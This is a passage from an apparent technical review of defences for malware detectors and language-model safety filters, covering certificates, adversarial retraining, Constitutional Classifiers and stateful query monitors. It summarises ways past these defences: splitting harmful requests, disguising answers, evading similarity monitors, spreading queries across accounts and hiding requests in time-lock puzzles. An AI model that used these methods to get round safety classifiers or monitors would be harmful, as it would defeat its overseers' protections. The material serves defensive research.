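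The certificate, like other proofs about features, covers real traffic only if it accounts for the side effects of real edits. Zaro's proof assumes the server's responses stay fixed, but a server may respond differently when an attacker changes the requests.

### Certificates on features and hidden layers

Side effects matter even more when the radius is small. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to 2,381 features of a Windows program, which they divide into groups of about 50. In each of 50 copies, they set 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. The detector classifies each copy, and each result counts as one vote. They then calculate a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes and put it into the Gaussian radius formula from image classification.

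The formula assumes noise on every feature, but this method adds noise to only about 8% of them in each copy. For example, a detector might flag a file if one feature exceeds 5, and a malicious file might have a value of 5.001. That feature is zero in 20% of the copies, noisy in 8% and exact in 72%. The detector flags about 76% of the copies, or 38 out of 50, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.02. Yet lowering the feature by 0.002, which is within that radius, reduces the share of flagged copies to about 4% and the file passes, so the radius is not a valid certificate for this method.

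Giri and colleagues' experiments don't make up for the missing proof. When they altered malware with a program that rewrites its machine code, the undefended detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The gap was large only when they also added random noise to the features. At the highest noise level, the undefended detector caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise, and random noise is a much weaker test than changes chosen by an attacker.

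Some guarantees apply to numbers even further from what the attacker edits. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, which detects prompt injections from a language model's internal activations. They calculate how far these activations can shift before AEGIS flags a harmless text. But an attacker edits words, and the calculation doesn't limit how far a changed word can shift the activations. Even if it did, the guarantee wouldn't prevent evasion, because it concerns false alarms on harmless text.

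With text, a certified radius can also be too large. Huang and colleagues point out that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". If a sentiment classifier is certified to keep its label for "He likes cat" when any one word changes, it must give all three sentences the same label, so it gets at least one of the other two wrong. A prompt detector has the same problem wherever a single word separates a harmless request from a malicious one.

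### From "certified" to "secure"

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates can create a false sense of security, because people may take a guarantee about a small region as a guarantee about the whole system. The size of real attacks supports their concern. Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks, allowing up to 200 rounds of search per attempt, on an ordinary MalConv detector and on RS-Del with 97% of bytes deleted. Each pair of figures gives the attack success rate on the first and second collections of files:

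| What the attack changes | Median edit | Ordinary MalConv | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimportant header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| An obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| The location of pieces of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| Added sections from benign programs | 2.1 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

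A radius of 128 bytes would cover typical edits from the first two attacks, but those attacks hardly ever worked on the undefended detector. The three attacks that did work made edits more than a hundred times as large. RS-Del made some of these attacks less successful, though without any guarantee, and it made two of the six results for them worse.

Window voting certifies much larger edits, but only in a limited number of places. When a language model rewrites a program function by function, as in *LLMalMorph*, the changes can reach most of the windows and far exceed RS-Del's radius. Encrypting a program has the same effect.

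A certificate also doesn't show that the verdict is right. A detector that flags every file has an unlimited radius but is useless. In the voting example, an attacker who appends 56 benign-looking windows turns the vote into 16 malicious and 60 benign. The detector now labels the malware benign, and the margin of 44 certifies that wrong label for edits to up to 21 windows. Researchers avoid this problem in tests because they know the true labels, but a user sees only a verdict and a radius. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the existence of a certificate doesn't reveal whether an attacker has already altered the input.

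A proof that uses a Euclidean radius covers only changes whose combined size falls within that radius, so it protects poorly against an attacker who changes many features slightly. With 2,381 features, a valid radius of 0.25 would cover an equal change to every feature only if each changed by less than about 0.005. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the radius learn where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

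Smoothing is also slow. With 95% of bytes deleted, Huang and colleagues took 65 hours to certify the first test set of about 14,000 files, or roughly 17 seconds per file. The ordinary detector labelled the whole set in five minutes. A deployed detector could skip the certificate and just take the vote, but making 1,000 thinned copies of a 1 MB file still took about ten seconds, and Microsoft's 2020 competition allowed only five seconds per file. The code was unoptimised, and a company could divide the work among many processors because the copies are independent. Window voting avoids most of this computation because the classifier reads each window only once. Exact methods for neural networks need more time and memory as the network grows.

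Defenders of certificates can reply that partial protection is safer than none. Within its limits, a valid certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the whole detector and has unlimited computing power, which no attack test can guarantee. The set of programs RS-Del covers also includes every broken or harmless program within the radius, so the detector may resist many working attacks that the proof doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues accept these extra programs because nobody knows how to describe exactly which programs still work. They also argue that attacks built from many small edits take more effort as the edit distance grows.

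Their best evidence that a small radius matters comes from YARA, a tool that security companies use to search files for known patterns. In a sample of files, 83% of the matches with one set of YARA rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of those matches with an edit of that size. A detector with a 128-byte certificate would still flag the edited file. This is an advantage over signatures, but attackers can usually change more than 128 bytes if they have to. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, and object mainly to presenting it as a general guarantee. Huang and colleagues say that certification against attacks that change thousands or millions of bytes is an open challenge.

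## Retraining on generated attacks and watching for repeated queries

A certificate covers only the changes its designer described in advance, and the most effective attacks on malware detectors go well beyond those. Defenders can also retrain the detector on attacks made against it and watch for the runs of similar queries that attackers usually make when searching for an evasion.

### Training against an opponent who adapts

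In adversarial training, the attacks change as the detector does. Let θ stand for the detector's weights, and let the loss be a number that is large when the detector labels an input wrongly. Over all training examples x with correct labels y, the designer looks for the θ that minimises

the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's best move against the current detector. The designer then chooses weights that keep the average loss low after that move. For a benign file, A(x) usually contains only the file itself, since its author has no reason to disguise it.

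Adding a fixed batch of old attacks to the training data solves an easier problem than stopping an attacker who adapts, because those attacks are the ones that worked best against an earlier detector. Suppose a detector treats both help menus and uninstallers as signs of a benign program. Training it on malware with added help menus teaches it to ignore help menus, but it may then rely more on uninstallers, which appear in none of the attacks. The attacker can then add uninstallers instead.

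Designers can't calculate the inner maximum exactly for most detectors and real programs, so they approximate it using the attacks a tool finds. If the tool is weak, they underestimate the loss.

### One loop, round by round

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, set a random forest against MAB-Malware, the tool that learns which file edits work. They ran the experiment separately on three malware families, each with 250 malicious and 250 benign files, which they divided into training, validation and test sets. The loop worked as follows:

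1. Train the detector on unaltered files.
2. Run MAB-Malware on the malicious training files to find versions that evade the detector.
3. Add those versions to the training data, labelled malicious, and keep the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the detector, then attack it again, starting from the original malware.
5. Stop when the attack finds no new evasions.

They then attacked malware from the test set. The table compares the evasion rates with those of a detector retrained only once:

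| Malware family | No retraining | One round | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat, where the attack produced 155 evasive files in each of three successive rounds and then none. For Strab the counts were 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1, so a designer who stopped when the count fell to 25 would have missed the rebound in the next round.

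The percentages imply that each test set held only about 50 malicious files. Strab's 1.9% is one file out of 53, and the paper's claim that the loop raised the attacker's average number of queries a hundredfold, from 31 to 3,118, is based on that same file. Even if none of 50 files evades detection, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 6%. The test sets also had too few benign files to measure a false positive rate near the 0.1% that malware detection often requires.

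Jurečková and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box and the outcome as close to an equilibrium. But MAB-Malware, as originally designed, uses only the detector's labels. The retraining loop shows that this tool stopped finding evasions, but a better-informed attacker might still find some.

In Hu and Tan's experiment, by contrast, MalGAN kept defeating the retrained detector. The results probably differ because MAB-Malware makes only a few kinds of edits, such as appending content or renaming sections, and a detector can learn the traces each one leaves. MalGAN could add features in any combination, and nobody had to build the resulting programs. A language model that rewrites source code has far more options than MAB-Malware, so a few rounds of retraining may not cover them all.

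### Attacks the detector did not train on

Jurečková and colleagues did not test their detectors against any other attack. In other studies, detectors have often done poorly in such tests, including the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained and the drift-adapting detector that Li, Akil and Bertino attacked.

The designer therefore has to decide what kind of attacks to generate. Altering lists of features is fast, but the detector can lose accuracy by training on lists that no real program could have. Altering working programs avoids this but takes much longer. At three minutes per app, one round of attacks on 10,000 malicious apps would take 500 hours on a single machine, and the loop needs several rounds.

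In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed a compromise for Android malware. A defender only needs to know that some working app could have a given list of features, and doesn't need the app itself. So they learned from ordinary apps which features occur together. For example, an app that calls the function for sending text messages also needs permission to send them. When a simulated attack adds one feature, their method also adds the features that occur with it.

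Retraining on a wide variety of these lists improved robustness by 77.9% against working apps altered in ways the defender had not anticipated. This is better evidence than a test against the attack used in training, although the attackers could only add features. Retraining on the lists was also up to 70 times faster than training on working apps. However, the method learns its rules from existing apps, so it may exclude unusual combinations that an attacker could build.

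### Robustness as the data age

A detector that resists current attacks must also work on newer software. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested this on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It trained seven types of detector on one year's apps and tested them on apps from other years, with and without an attack. It then repeated the tests with detectors retrained on all the data up to a given year. The retraining added newer apps but no generated attacks.

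Without retraining, accuracy under attack fell further below its same-year level as the gap between training and test years grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss was between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that a longer gap always brought a larger loss. Retraining helped with some features and not with others:

| Features | Apps run on | Ordinary accuracy, one year's data | Ordinary accuracy, retrained | Accuracy under attack, one year's data | Accuracy under attack, retrained |
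|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and similar declarations | Emulator | 80.7% | 82.7% | 49.8% | 56.3% |
| Permissions and similar declarations | Real phones | 86.1% | 87.4% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Counts of system calls | Emulator | 74.3% | 60.5% | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| Counts of system calls | Real phones | 78.2% | 69.3% | 77.3% | 66.6% |

With declared features, retraining raised accuracy under attack by 2 to 7 percentage points. But the attack also reversed a larger share of correct decisions, up from 18% to 24% on real phones, so even here the benefit is uncertain. The amount of data was not decisive. On real phones, a training set about a seventh of the size, drawn from the same span of years, gave 64.2% accuracy under attack.

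Retraining made the detectors that used system calls worse, with or without an attack. The paper suggests that old examples can dilute what a detector learns about current apps. Training on only the most recent three years helped slightly, but accuracy stayed well below that of the detectors trained on a single year.

The small gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack in the system-call rows is weak evidence that behavioural features are robust. The attack could change each count by at most one, and the researchers calculated it on a simple surrogate rather than on the detectors. Nearly all of a second attack's changes disappeared when they rounded the features to valid values, so they rightly did not treat its failure as evidence of robustness. Neither attack produced a working app.

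### Detectors trained on text that models write

Anthropic uses language models to write training data for detectors that protect its chatbot, Claude. The process starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and what to block. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making restricted chemicals. Models then generate examples of both allowed and blocked content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the training data also included jailbreak attempts from automated attack tools.

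Anthropic then invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field, and told them how the system was built. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours searching (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). This was a tougher test than rerunning the training attacks, because people could invent methods that the tools had not produced.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

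Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer to look harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced its score on a test of advanced science from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%.

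Their main remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. To reduce its cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and later replaced that with a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give:

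| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly much cheaper to run, with Anthropic putting its overhead at about 1% of the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because the estimate is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. The evidence is even weaker because attackers build on their earlier attempts.

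Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% improvement, came before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme hadn't found one for the two-stage cascade either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In the final system, the first-stage probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so an attacker who evades the probe also avoids the second stage, as in other cascades that clear inputs early. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder to manipulate than a model's output, but Cunningham and colleagues analysed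 the probe in detail using a fixed collection of jailbreaks, not attacks designed against it.

A written constitution makes it easier to retrain a classifier when the rules change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for one of its 2026 models, generated new training data and retrained the classifier to permit more harmless uses. Developers must still trade missed attacks against false positives. In its account of the same model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says it widened the "safety margin" of requests it blocks as a precaution and accepted more false positives.

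Automated attackers have since defeated Constitutional Classifiers as well. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks but triggered many flags during its search. The institute concluded that defenders should also monitor queries in batches.

### Fingerprints of a search

Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to detect attackers searching for an input that evades the detector. An ordinary detector classifies each input alone, so it treats the hundredth near-copy of a file the same as the first. A run of near-copies is suspicious because attackers who edit one input a little at a time produce many more of them than most ordinary users do.

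Comparing every new query with every old one in full would be slow. *Blacklight*, a 2022 defence for image classifiers by Huiying Li, Shawn Shan and colleagues, instead gives each query a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Slide a short window along the values and compute a hash of each window's contents. A hash is a number that changes unpredictably if anything in the window changes.
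3. Keep a small, fixed number of the largest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. Raise an alarm if the fingerprint shares enough hashes with a stored one.

A small colour image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values each. Changing one value affects at most 20 of those windows, or 0.7%. If the fingerprint keeps 50 hashes, the change removes fewer than one on average, so the original and changed images still match. Two unrelated images should share almost no hashes. In the designers' tests, Blacklight caught most query-based attacks after a handful of queries.

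PEberus, the ensemble that won Microsoft's 2020 competition, applied the same idea to programs, using a simpler measure of similarity. Its monitor stored every file the system flagged. When the other components passed a new file, the monitor compared its byte statistics with those of the stored files and flagged it if it was close enough to any of them. The monitor could therefore still catch a detected file that an attacker had slowly edited until the classifiers passed it.

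Quiring and colleagues considered storing every file, including those that looked benign, which would also have revealed searches that never triggered an alarm. They decided against it because the organisers might submit the same benign files repeatedly to check the false positive rate, and the monitor would have flagged the repeats. Ordinary users cause the same problem when they scan successive versions of a program. Storing only flagged files reduces these false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. If the classifiers wrongly flag one version of a harmless program, the monitor may keep flagging later versions even after the developer removes whatever caused the mistake.

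The competition is weak evidence that the monitor itself works, because Quiring and colleagues don't report how many files the monitor stopped that the other components had missed, and the leading attacker sent few queries.

### Attackers who avoid looking repetitive

An attacker can adapt to the monitor as well as to the detector. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested attackers who first used queries to learn how a monitor judged similarity, then kept their attack queries different enough to avoid a match. This raised success rates against recent stateful defences, including Blacklight, from almost zero to almost 100% on several image datasets, with a reasonable number of queries.

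A designer can respond by matching inputs that are less alike, but this causes more false alarms on innocent ones. Generative attackers make the choice harder because when a language model rewrites a program or rewords a prompt, two attempts with the same purpose may share little text or code. The attacker gets this variety without studying the monitor. Comparing the behavior of programs or the meaning of prompts should withstand rewriting better than comparing bytes or words. But many harmless programs also behave alike, so such a monitor would need other evidence that the queries belong to one search.

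The monitor's response also reveals information to the attacker. A special error message, for example, reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one. PEberus returned its usual malicious label, so the attacker couldn't tell whether the monitor or a classifier was responsible. A company could reveal even less by answering normally and sending the account to an analyst, but some attacks would succeed while the analyst worked.

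### When the defender can't see the search

Stateful detection works only if the attacker's queries reach the defender. An attacker who practises on a close surrogate model may need to submit only a few finished attacks, and the maker of a product that works offline may never see the queries an attacker runs on a purchased copy.

Attackers who have to query the real service can spread their attempts over several accounts. If a monitor checked each account separately and reacted at the fifth similar query, an attacker could send four from each account. Twelve accounts would be enough for 46 queries, the longest median search in Nasr and colleagues' tests of prompt detectors.

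Comparing queries across all accounts closes that gap, and both Blacklight and PEberus worked this way. But a larger store of queries produces more accidental matches. If an innocent query has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of matching each stored query, about 1% of innocent queries would set off a false alarm with 10 million stored queries, and 63% would with a billion. Deleting old records limits these false alarms but helps an attacker who is willing to wait.

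Even an imperfect monitor can be useful if getting caught ends the search. Let p be the chance that an attempt evades the detector, and d the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker. The attacker then succeeds before being caught with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 1% and d is 5%, this is about 17%, whereas an attacker who could keep trying without risk would almost certainly succeed eventually. But if the attacker can open a new account after each exposure, a success takes six accounts on average. The protection then depends on how hard it is to replace an account, so identity checks or a paid subscription may slow an attacker more than a better measure of similarity would.

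## Limits that hold for every detector

A successful attack shows that one detector fails, but a better design might have withstood it. Some theorems rule out whole classes of detectors, including ones nobody has built yet. A theorem applies only when its premises hold, so a defender can avoid its conclusion by building a system for which one of them is false.

### No program recognises every virus

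Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects others, meaning that it alters them so that they carry a copy of it, possibly a changed one. He argued that no program D can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. If D existed, someone could write a program V that contains D and works as follows:

1. V runs D on V itself.
2. If D answers "virus", V does nothing.
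3. If D answers "not a virus", V infects another program.

Whichever answer the detector D gives about the program V is wrong. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, describes a small gap that Franz Steinparz found in this argument. If D is itself a virus, V infects something just by running D, so the answer "virus" is correct.

A second proof closes the gap using the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans takes any program P, redirects its file changes to temporary copies so that P can't infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The result is a virus if and only if P stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Similar arguments apply to almost any other question about what a program will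 do.

David Chess and Steve White later extended Cohen's argument to a single virus that keeps rewriting itself. For any detector, one version of this virus contains that detector and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. So no detector can recognise every version without also raising a false alarm.

These proofs assume that a detector must be right about every program, but a defender doesn't need that. The theorem guarantees at least one mistake but doesn't establish how common mistakes are. In Cohen's example, the defender can flag V. That is a false alarm, but V does nothing once flagged, so few users would miss it. Cohen wrote that defenders might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others.

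Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that works in this way. It checks whether a program's code contains malicious patterns of behaviour, a problem that is undecidable in general, and answers either "yes" or "don't know". In its designers' tests, it recognised all 14 variants of two email worms but none of the seven variants of a third, because the prototype couldn't handle one software library. It raised no false alarms on the benign programs it could analyse, about 98% of the sample.

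The proofs also assume unlimited memory. Evans points out that a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has a finite number of possible states, so a program that runs for more steps than there are states must be repeating itself. In principle, a detector could simulate the program for that many steps and always get the right answer. But the number of states is 2^131,072, which has nearly 40,000 digits (the essay mistakenly says 81), so this is impractical. Limiting the length of the virus also makes the problem decidable, but it is then NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, though many ordinary cases may still be easy.

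### When malicious inputs resemble benign ones

A detector with unlimited computing power can still fail if its evidence doesn't separate malicious inputs from benign ones. The total variation distance δ measures how well the evidence could separate them. It is the largest difference, over all possible sets of inputs, between the probability that a malicious input falls in the set and the probability that a benign one does. It is 0 if malicious and benign inputs follow the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap.

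The inputs that a detector flags are one such set, and the two probabilities are then its true and false positive rates. Therefore

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ δ.

If δ is 0.10 and the false positive rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of attacks. At those rates, if one input in 1,000 is malicious, only about 1% of alarms will be for actual attacks. Randomising the detector doesn't raise the limit, because a randomised detector's performance is an average over fixed detectors.

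The true limit can be even lower. Suppose a phishing detector can see only what kind of message it has received:

| Kind of message | Share of honest messages | Share of phishing messages |
|---|---|---|
| General enquiry | 50% | 45% |
| Meeting request | 30% | 25% |
| Payment request | 20% | 30% |

Here δ is 0.10, and a detector reaches that limit by flagging every payment request. It catches 30% of phishing messages but also flags 20% of honest ones. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector can flag only one payment request in 20, chosen at random, and it then catches 1.5% of phishing messages.

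Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this reasoning to detectors that try to distinguish text written by AI from text written by people. They averaged the highest possible true positive rate over all false positive rates, which gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2.

When δ is 0.10, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595, while guessing gives 0.5. A detector can catch 90% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate only if δ is at least 0.89.

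The formula doesn't show that detection must get harder as models improve unless one also assumes, as Sadasivan and colleagues do, that better models write more like people, which reduces δ. Their estimates of δ fell as models grew, both on artificial data and for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But for GPT-2 they first merged the vocabulary into five groups, because there are far too many possible texts to compare directly. Merging can hide differences but not create them, so the GPT-2 estimate is only a lower limit on δ, which may not have fallen. They acknowledge that δ is extremely hard to measure.

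Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has several samples from the same source, such as many posts from one social media account. If the samples are independent and δ is above zero, the distance between collections approaches 1 as they grow. Detection needs on the order of 1/δ² samples, multiplied by a factor that rises slowly with the accuracy required.

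In the phishing example, a detector could flag any sender with at least 31 payment requests among 100 messages. It would catch about 45% of phishing senders and wrongly flag 0.6% of honest ones. With 400 messages and a cut-off of 100 payment requests, it would catch about 99% of phishing senders and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest ones. Chakraborty and colleagues saw a similar effect in real text when giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 73% to 97%.

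Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who sends one message to one company provides only one sample, while one who sends thousands can divide them among accounts so that the detector can't link them. Attackers can also change what they send. If the phishing senders made payment requests 20% of the time and sent other kinds of message in the same proportions as honest senders, δ would be zero, and no number of messages would be enough to identify them by message type alone.

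A phishing message can use the same words as an honest one. A supplier may genuinely ask for an invoice to be paid into a new bank account, and a stranger can send the same request to commit fraud. The two requests differ in who sent them and who owns the account, so a detector that reads only the text may have little evidence to tell them apart.

A malware file can resemble a benign one, especially if encryption hides its contents, but the malware must still act on the victim's computer. Ransomware, for example, must make the victim's files unreadable. If a detector can observe an action that every attack needs and benign programs never take, δ is 1 and the bound allows perfect detection. Few actions meet both conditions. Backup tools also encrypt files, and administrators use remote-control software that works much like an intruder's. The detector may then need information about whether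 the user authorised the action.

### What robust detection would imply

The statistical bound compares whole populations of inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) instead considers an attacker who alters one input by at most a distance e. The detector in this paper is a classifier that can also refuse to give a label. It is robust at distance e if it labels the original input correctly and, for every altered version within e, either gives the correct label or refuses.

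Refusing looks easier than finding the right label. But Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never refuses and is just as robust at distance e/2. Given a possibly altered input x′, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within e/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

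Suppose x′ is within e/2 of the original x. The search must find an input, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Call that input z. Both x and z are within e/2 of x′, so they are at most e apart. The detector's guarantee therefore covers z, so z's label must be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

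The search may take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. It is still useful for checking claims about detectors, because the new classifier needs no extra training data. If a detector's reported robustness implies a classifier far better than any researchers have built, that figure is probably wrong.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best at the time. Miller and colleagues had reported results equivalent to 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30% accuracy. Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector of altered handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a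 different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

Most of the 14 designers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks. Results with proofs were consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector reached 37% accuracy at one distance, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance. But the check can only identify implausibly strong claims, so a detector with a modest but false claim would pass.

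Tramèr accepts that slow computation might itself provide robustness, in which case an unusually robust but slow classifier would be no surprise. However, he argues that the evidence available at the time suggested that classifiers lacked data rather than computing power.

The theorem also needs a true distance, which is the same in both directions and obeys the rule used for z. Many limits on malware edits don't define such a distance. If an attacker can add content but not remove it, the search in step 2 might find a file z that can be turned into x′ but can't be made from x. The detector's guarantee then doesn't cover z, and the proof fails. Monotonic detectors rely on this asymmetry for their guarantee against attackers who only add content.

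### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Companies often put a small, fast detector in front of a large language model to filter out harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter can tell the two sources apart if it has much less computing time than the model.

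The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

The cryptographic assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues use a design in which the solver must repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. There is no known way to skip steps without knowing the primes, but the puzzle's maker knows them and can take a shortcut. A large quantum computer could break this design. Other researchers have built puzzles from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many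 dimensions, and these may resist quantum computers.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for many claims that problems are hard. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions.

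The refutation doesn't break time-lock puzzles, because their security rests on a different assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, and they consider a weaker hypothesis about 3-SAT still plausible. Algorithms for finding a number's prime factors were already much faster than exponential, and cryptographers choose numbers large enough to allow for that.

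Rewriting a puzzle as a 3-SAT problem can also add so many variables that the speed-up disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes this obstacle for several problems about networks. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would be far more serious, because it would undermine most of modern cryptography.

Ball and colleagues also proved that a filter can fail even when it has more computing time than the model, if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. The proofs need only standard assumptions about encryption. Checking the model's answers instead of the prompts doesn't always help, because determining whether an answer is harmful may take too much computation.

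The easiest premise to deny seems to be that the model behaves as the proof requires. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. An ordinary model would probably treat such a prompt as the innocent text it appears to be. The theorem therefore shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but not that filters must fail for any particular one. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography, such as the flaw behind the 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't establish how likely such a model is. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on prompt filters succeeded without any cryptography.

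A defender can also give the filter more time or access to the model's internals. The theorem assumes that a deployed filter has no such access. Probes like the one in Anthropic's classifiers do read the internals, so they benefit from computation that the model has already done. If the model solved a puzzle that hid a request, its activations might reveal the request, though no theorem guarantees that a probe would recognise it.

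Ball and colleagues question the point of a filter as powerful as the model, since the operator could use the filter in the model's place. But a system trained to judge requests isn't necessarily good at carrying them out. An operator might also reasonably pay for both the filter and the model if a missed attack would do enough damage.

### Giving a correct answer without spotting the attack

Flagging an attack is not always necessary. An AI agent that encounters a prompt injection is safe if it carries out the user's request anyway, even if it doesn't notice the injection. Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser called this mitigation, as opposed to detection, in the title of a 2025 paper, since revised and renamed. The current version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), compares two kinds of defender. One publishes a fixed model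 and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. The other also does extra computation after seeing the attacker's inputs, and can change its answers.

One paper on classification proves that, if one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, either a single attack fools every weaker defender or a single defence withstands every weaker attacker. It presents both outcomes as good news, because a defender can either use the defence or stop looking for one at that level of resources.

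The guarantees are weak, however. In one example, the attack only has to make each defender wrong on 10% of its inputs while changing how often the defender flags inputs by at most 1 percentage point. The defence counts as successful if it either keeps errors to 25% or flags attacks at a rate that differs from the usual one by 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small would take at least tens of thousands of inputs, and possibly hundreds of millions, so the difference can't help a company decide about a single file.

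For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, they construct a case in which only the second kind of defender succeeds. Its extra computation is roughly √S, where S is the training budget, so it is far less than training itself. No fixed model trained with a budget of order S can do as well, even with a rule for flagging inputs. The proof relies on several advanced cryptographic assumptions and the task is artificial, so the result shows that extra computation can help, but not how much it helps a real chatbot.

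The result for generative tasks doesn't apply to a malware scanner. A scanner has only two possible answers, and answering correctly on an altered malicious file means detecting it.

### Behaviour, evidence and computation

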